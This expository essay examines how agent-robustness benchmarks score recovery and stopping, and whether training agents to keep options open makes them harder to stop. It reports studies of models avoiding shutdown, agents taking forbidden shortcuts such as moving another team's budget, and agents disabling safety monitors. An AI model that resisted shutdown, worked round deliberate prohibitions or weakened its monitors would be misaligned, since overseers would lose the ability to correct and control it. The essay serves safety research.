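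Asking a model only once also undercounts the strategies it can find. When Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise twice on 20 of the problems, the total rose from 144 strategies to 167 and then 177. The gains shrank, but the first run had missed nearly a fifth of the strategies found across all three. These results don't show that a model would turn to a second strategy if its first one failed. Testing that requires a task in which the first strategy fails and nobody mentions alternatives.

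### Credit for stopping

When no workable plan remains, the best an agent can do is stop and say so. Most benchmarks score this as zero, the same as failing, so an agent that maximises its score should always keep trying. If success earns 1 point and the tester deducts *c* points for a false or harmful attempt, an agent should stop when its chance of success is below c/(1 + c). This threshold is 20% for a deduction of 0.25 and 50% for a deduction of 1.

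Chen and colleagues left an explicit reward for stopping out of Bench2Robust because agents might learn to stop too soon. For example, if a third of the tasks are impossible and stopping on those earns full credit, an agent that immediately stops on every task scores 33%.

One answer is to report both how often the agent stops on impossible tasks and how often it stops on possible ones. Stopping on 80% of impossible tasks is impressive if the agent stops on only 5% of possible ones, but an agent that stops on 80% of both can't tell them apart.

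An agent's confidence may be another clue. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service tasks and general-assistant tasks such as web research. Each agent attempted every task five times.

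Three of the measures concern confidence. Calibration compares stated confidence with the actual success rate, discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and the Brier score reflects both. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always says it is 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding when to stop. In the tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones. The agents gave their confidence only after finishing, so even good discrimination wouldn't show that they could have stopped in time.

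### How often do routes close?

Suppose agent X succeeds 90% of the time normally and 30% when its usual route is closed, while agent Y succeeds 80% and 60% of the time. Their overall success rates depend on how often the tester closes the route:

| Share of episodes with a closure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 84% | 78% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

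Y is better only if the route closes in more than a quarter of episodes. A tester who closes it in half of them will recommend Y, even to a user who would encounter a closure once a year.

In Bench2Robust's retail results, Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-8B 71.9% to 67.0% without faults but lost 25.2% to 41.9% with them. The two models would tie if about 23% of episodes had faults as severe as those in the test. This estimate is rough because the 4.9-point gap without faults has a standard error of about 3 points.

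Rabanser and colleagues avoid choosing a mixture by dividing an agent's accuracy when faults occur by its accuracy when they don't, and capping the result at 1. X scores 0.33 on this measure and Y scores 0.75, so Y ranks higher however rare closures are. But an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time in both conditions scores 1. The ratio measures how much of its normal performance an agent keeps, but users can't rely on it to decide which agent to choose.

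The kind of fault matters at least as much. Rabanser and colleagues set the probability of a fault at 20%, and most of the models they tested scored close to the maximum. Chen and colleagues set it at 40%, sometimes blocked a tool for a whole episode, and found large drops in performance. The faults Rabanser and colleagues used were probably easier to get past. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, since Rabanser and colleagues included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. They acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents face in practice.

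### When consistency counts against an agent

An agent with several plans can lose points for using more than one. One consistency measure proposed by Rabanser and colleagues compares the actions an agent takes when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Suppose an agent has two equally good plans with no actions in common, and in five runs it uses one plan three times and the other twice. Six of the ten pairs of runs differ completely, so the agent scores 0.4, while an agent that repeats a single plan scores 1. The lower consistency score reduces the first agent's overall reliability score by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it succeeds every time.

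Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. They acknowledge that varied routes can help an agent get past obstacles, and suggest leaving out the consistency measure when flexibility matters. But this loses useful information, because an agent should ideally behave predictably until it learns that conditions have changed, and then behave differently.

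Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, offers a measure of the second part. It compares an agent's choices in the same visible situation after it has received two different pieces of information:

d = Σ |π(a | o, h₀) − π(a | o, h₁)|

Here o is what the agent sees now, h₀ and h₁ are its internal memories after each piece of information, and the sum runs over its possible actions. At a fork in the road, an agent that takes the bridge when told it is open and the ferry when told the bridge is shut has a behavioural distance d of 2. An agent that always takes the bridge has a distance of 0, and so does one that chooses by tossing a coin, even though its entropy is the maximum possible.

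Galozy tested this in a grid world where the reward was in one of two places and a short detour revealed which. One policy made the detour and used what it learned, so its behavioural distance was 2. Another skipped the detour and always went to the same place, so its behavioural distance was 0. When the reward was in that place 90% of the time, the second policy earned a high return. When Galozy reversed the odds without retraining, the second policy's return fell sharply, while the first policy's stayed stable. Across mixtures of the two policies, robustness to the reversal roughly followed behavioural distance, and the return under the original odds did not predict it.

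A short proof shows why distance matters. Suppose the right choice earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. An agent with a distance of 0 can't average more than 5 under the least favourable odds, because anything that helps it in one case hurts it in the other. Galozy's bound stops being informative once the distance, d, reaches 1, but tightening one step of the proof gives a limit of 5 + 2.5d, which is 7.5 at a distance of 1 and reaches 10 only at a distance of 2.

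Ordinary training can weaken this ability without lowering the score. Galozy first trained agents with memory on two equally common conditions until their distance was above 1.9, then continued training with one condition occurring 98% of the time. Averaged over ten runs, the distance fell to 1.37, while the return under the common condition stayed close to the best possible, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the loss. Performance fell when the rare condition became common. Making the network four times as wide didn't prevent the loss.

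These tasks are very small. A large distance also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent that takes the ferry when the bridge is open and the bridge when it is shut has a distance of 2 but always chooses wrongly. The tester also has to know which two pieces of information to compare. Even so, unlike entropy or the number of plans, the measure can distinguish switching in response to evidence from random variety.

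### What a convincing benchmark would need

Each task must offer several routes that work, and closing one must not close the others. The tester can check this by completing each task by each route while the others are closed. These checks are worthwhile because even established benchmarks contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

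Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks with three routes each. The tester runs each task with all routes open, with all of them closed, and with each route as the only one open. When only one route is open, the agent gets one of three levels of help: no information, news that its usual route has closed, or the name of the open route. That makes 11 versions of each task. Running every version ten times takes 5,500 runs, or 500 per version across the benchmark, which is enough to detect fairly small differences in the averages.

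Some tasks should include a step that the agent can't undo, because a test that always lets the agent go back won't show whether it commits to a plan too early. Researchers should report results separately for each kind of change, alongside normal performance, so that users can account for how often they expect each change to occur. To show that a training method creates a repertoire of plans, researchers would also need to freeze the agent's weights during the test and compare it with an agent that had the same amount of ordinary training.

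The benchmark also has to keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new versions of tasks, for example by renaming fields or altering how tools respond, and retesting agents at regular intervals. Some kinds of change should not appear in training. Otherwise, an agent can learn that there is always a ferry when the bridge closes in a test, and then look for a ferry on a river that doesn't have one.

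## Does training agents to keep options open make them harder to stop?

In the examples so far, the bridge was closed by bad luck, and an agent did well if it crossed the river some other way. But the police may have closed the bridge on purpose, or the operator may want the agent to stay where it is. An agent that is good at getting round obstacles could then also get round limits that people set deliberately. An agent that values having options also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can do nothing once it is off.

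### Why most rewards favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues proved that in certain decision problems, most reward functions favour actions that leave more outcomes reachable. Suppose an agent has two choices at the start:

- Start → Off
- Start → Road → East Town or West Town

The agent stays for good wherever it ends up, and it aims only to maximize its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to Off, East Town and West Town. Off gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the best policy is to take the road. With nine towns and ten different rewards, the agent should avoid Off in nine arrangements out of ten.

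The general proof starts with any arrangement of rewards that makes Off the best choice. Swapping the rewards for Off and East Town then makes the road better. Every arrangement that favours Off therefore has a partner that favours the road. This means at least half of the arrangements that favour either choice favour the road, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

The swap works only if the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with only the labels changed, and the agent has no other way to reach either set. If the agent discounts later rewards, the timing must also match. Here the agent reaches Off in one step and a town in two, so the discounted version of the theorem doesn't cover this example, though the long-run version does.

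Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the return of the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is the discount. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The road has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Option value is calculated the same way, but with uncertainty about the bridge instead of the goal.

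But that uncertainty is the observer's. An agent that knows it earns the most in East Town has no use for West Town, just as the reward-maximising agent in the river example had no use for the ferry. More power isn't always better for a randomly chosen goal either. In one of the paper's examples, going north keeps three end states reachable and going north-east keeps only two, but north-east is still the best choice for two-thirds of reward functions because north is a detour.

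### Does the result apply to trained agents?

The theorem concerns optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose a good reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Turner and Tadepalli that replaces optimality with a broader condition, which is that changing the decision-maker's objective can redirect it towards different goals.

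*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers what an agent might learn from limited training. Many goals fit the same training rewards, because those rewards don't cover situations the agent never met. Suppose Off and the two towns are all new to the agent. If it is equally likely to have learned any of the six arrangements of rewards, it will choose Off one time in three. With nine towns, it will choose Off one time in ten.

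In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and giving them more bad options for what to do with the snake hardly changes that. Modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new situations. This is a strong objection to the calculation, but it leaves open whether training has taught a given agent anything about shutdown, and Thorstad accepts that current training may contain too few examples.

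In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects to using the number of states to predict an agent's behaviour. He replaces Off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, so designers could make an agent safe by adding enough of these harmless states. If that seems absurd because the agent would treat all those states alike, then the number of states was not a good guide to its behaviour in the original case either.

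Dreamland doesn't remove the simpler worry that an agent with a parcel to deliver can't do so from Off or Dreamland. That worry rests on a claim about what the agent wants, rather than on a count of reward functions. Nor does it follow that the agent would harm people to stay on. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that an agent keen to preserve options might leave people in control, because removing them would leave it with fewer others to interact with.

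Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the part of the original idea that says power is useful for most goals. But it's often impossible to tell which of an agent's choices gives it more power without knowing its goals. If the bridge leads to two towns and the ferry to two different ones, neither choice clearly gives the agent more power. Tarsney expects the idea to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-total power.

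Experiments on language models don't settle the question. In a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, discussed by Thorstad, 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that they were about to be shut down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, explaining how to comply eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models. Much of the resistance therefore looks like models persisting with an assigned task under unclear instructions, which is still a concern when training agents to persist.

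*The Veto Variable* concludes that it is still unknown whether leading models internally assign negative value to shutdown. It also notes Turner's later warning that trained policies don't necessarily pursue the reward used to train them. The theorems justify testing for shutdown avoidance, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it will be.

### Knowing a way round and wanting one

Most of the methods in the earlier sections give an agent more plans without giving it a reason to keep outcomes reachable. The six-legged robot got no reward for being able to use its stored gaits later, so its archive gave it no reason to avoid being switched off. Similarly, an agent that knows both the bridge and the ferry can let either one close and use the other.

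Having several plans makes an agent better able to get around a barrier if it has some other motive to do so. For example, an agent rewarded for crossing a river can use its ferry plan when another route is blocked. Diversity training can therefore make an agent harder to stop even if it never teaches the agent to value its options.

An entropy bonus comes closer to giving an agent a motive to avoid shutdown, because it rewards random choices that the agent can make only while it is running. Suppose an agent has finished its task and can choose freely between two harmless actions at every step. If α is the weight on the bonus, the agent receives about 0.69α per step. With a discount of 0.99, its future bonuses are worth 0.69α / (1 − 0.99), or about 69α. At α = 1, it would give up a reward of 60 to avoid shutdown, although it has nothing left to do. Designers can prevent this by continuing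 the bonus after shutdown in the training calculations, or by training the agent where it can't affect the off switch.

Another objective, empowerment, rewards control over the future directly. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives the definition of Salge and colleagues (2014), which treats the agent's actions as messages sent to its own later observations:

empowerment = max I(next n actions; observation after n steps)

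I is the mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. At the junction, the agent can go to the bridge, go to the ferry or wait, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Its empowerment is zero on the direct road, where it can only carry on, and also when it is switched off.

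Empowerment excludes variety that the agent doesn't control. Being able to press a button with either hand adds nothing if the result is the same, and neither does being blown about at random by the wind. If the agent chooses between two roads but ends up on the other one 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

This makes empowerment a better measure of useful options than action entropy, but more worrying to maximise. An agent rewarded only for empowerment would wait at the junction forever and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the designer chooses to look. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it differs between odd and even numbers of steps, however large those numbers are.

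### Penalising changes to what is possible

Other researchers use reachable outcomes to restrain an agent. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the present state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over states x of max(0, R(s₀, x) − R(s, x))

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s₀ is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The penalty counts only losses in reachability. An agent that sinks the ferry is penalized for every place it can no longer reach.

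Attainable utility preservation, a method Turner sets out in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), penalises gains as well. It gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward becomes:

r′ = r − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

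Qᵢ is the return the agent could get on extra goal i after an action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent could get a return of 5 on one such goal if it did nothing. Sinking the ferry lowers this to 0, and seizing a second boat raises it to 8. With a λ of 0.5 and no other extra goals, the penalty is 2.5 for sinking the ferry and 1.5 for seizing the boat.

| What the agent does | Empowerment | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
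|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks the ferry | Less reward | Penalty | Penalty |
| Seizes a second boat | More reward | No penalty | Penalty |
| Blocks a shutdown that is about to happen | More reward | No penalty | Penalty |

The most important difference is in the last row. If the agent did nothing, it would be shut down and could reach very few outcomes, so blocking the shutdown only adds outcomes it can reach. Relative reachability ignores these additions, while attainable utility preservation counts them as a large change. But if the agent disables its off switch long before anyone wants to use it, its ability to achieve goals hardly changes, and the attainable utility penalty may be too small to prevent this.

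These penalties can also discourage recovery. If a tree blocks the bridge, clearing it increases what the agent can reach, so attainable utility preservation penalizes the repair. Turner himself said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the method doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the objective its designers trained it on.

Both methods measure what the agent can do, which is only a rough guide to what people can do. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that designers should make people's long-term ability to control their lives a separate objective. They worry that an AI system can narrow someone's choices while doing what that person wants, because it also influences those wants. In their simulations, people's values shifted drastically even when the AI system's influence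 was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

An agent that protected people's options would leave them able to close a bridge and to switch the agent off. But people's options conflict, since closing the bridge for one person stops another from crossing it. Mitelut and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluating everyone's future agency is computationally intractable. For now, it is more practical to give the agent a short list of powers it must never take from people, such as the power to stop it.

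### A fault or a prohibition?

A blocked action often looks the same to an agent whether something has broken or someone has forbidden it. A refused login may mean that a password has expired or that the agent isn't allowed to use that account. Bench2Robust includes refused logins among its random faults, so an agent trained on it may learn to treat a refusal as something to work around.

Suppose the ferry earns 9 when the bridge is closed, but taking it does harm worth *H* if the closure was meant to keep the agent on this side. Asking first costs 1, and the agent then crosses only if it may. If *q* is the chance of a prohibition, crossing without asking is worth 9 − *qH* on average, and asking is worth 8 − 9*q*. The agent should therefore ask rather than cross when:

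q × (H − 9) > 1

With an *H* of 59, asking is better if more than 2% of closures are prohibitions. But if the training reward counts only crossings, *H* is zero. The agent then earns the most reward by never asking, however likely a prohibition is, so it has no incentive to learn to tell prohibitions from other closures.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what agents do when they have no permitted way to finish. The researchers gave ten language models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. With the official procedure open and the shortcut forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Saying the task was critical made no difference, but vague rules raised the number to 14.

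A closer review confirmed 83 shortcuts across all conditions, and in 74 of them the agent had first tried the official procedure. These agents detected that a plan had failed and switched to another, which is what recovery training rewards. In one task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget to cover a shortfall. GPT-5.5 faced the same block, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would rank GLM-5.1 higher.

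The models took 86 shortcuts across 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of them, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions. The tasks were short and simulated, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

Training an agent to persist can make it harder to stop. *openai shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's reports, describes a model that the company had trained to work for long periods without giving up, and that persisted past the limits of its test environment. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. OpenAI said it had not determined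 whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring.

### Teaching an agent when to stop

One answer is to put only authorised plans in the repertoire. This suits a robot with a stored archive or an agent with a written plan library, because someone can remove unacceptable plans before deployment. It works less well for a language model, which can invent a plan on the spot. Authorisation also depends on circumstances. The budget tool in *Instrumental Choices* was ordinary, but the transfer was wrong because the finance department had not approved it. A tool that refused transfers without that approval would be safer than a list of permitted plans.

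Designers can also count asking and stopping as plans. Many training methods exclude them by default. SMERL gives its diversity reward only to plans that earn nearly the best return, so a plan to stop and ask would not receive it, and Bench2Robust gives no reward for stopping in its scenario where nothing works. An archive could reserve a cell for stopping so no other plan could displace it, but the rule for choosing among plans would still have to select stopping at the right time.

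A small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices* suggests that models take fewer shortcuts when they have an approved way to report that the official procedure is blocked. In the three tasks with the most shortcuts, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked, but in 4 of 18 when they could also report the block. Two kinds of reminder about the rules worked just as well, so the benefit may have come partly from drawing attention to the rules.

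The agent also needs practice with cases where it should stop. The most useful examples would come in pairs, with the same barrier and the same ferry but different evidence about why the bridge is closed. The agent should cross in one case and stop in the other, so it can't succeed by always crossing or always stopping. Prohibitions must stay common enough in training, because the agents in Galozy's experiments partly lost their ability to respond to evidence once one of the two conditions became rare.

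Such training may not carry over to new settings, since the retail recovery training helped little with other tasks. During long tasks, an agent may also forget a prohibition. OpenAI reports that its models got worse at remembering instructions the longer they worked, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. The company also built tests from real incidents and found that models that improved on these tests behaved more safely in use.

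Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to remove the motive for avoiding shutdown instead. As Thorstad describes it, their method trains agents to be neutral about how long they run by rewarding them for making every available episode length equally likely, which is an entropy bonus on the time of shutdown. Thorstad objects that the method wastes opportunities. If an agent could collect one coin in a short episode or ten in a long one, a neutral agent would average 5.5 coins, while an ordinary one would extend the episode and collect ten.

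That is a serious drawback when running longer is harmless, though it may be worth accepting when people need to control how long the agent runs. An agent that is neutral about when it stops may also still take forbidden routes while it is running, such as driving round a police barrier.

Even an agent that respects every prohibition is harder to oversee if it has many ways of acting. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL's varied behaviour can make an agent less predictable. With five policies, a tester has to check five behaviours instead of one, and the agent might try all five in any of 120 orders. A monitor that looks for unusual actions will also raise more false alarms, or miss more real problems, if the agent's normal behaviour varies widely. Labelled plans make oversight easier because, unlike with a single random policy, a tester can run each plan separately and a monitor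 can record which one is in use.
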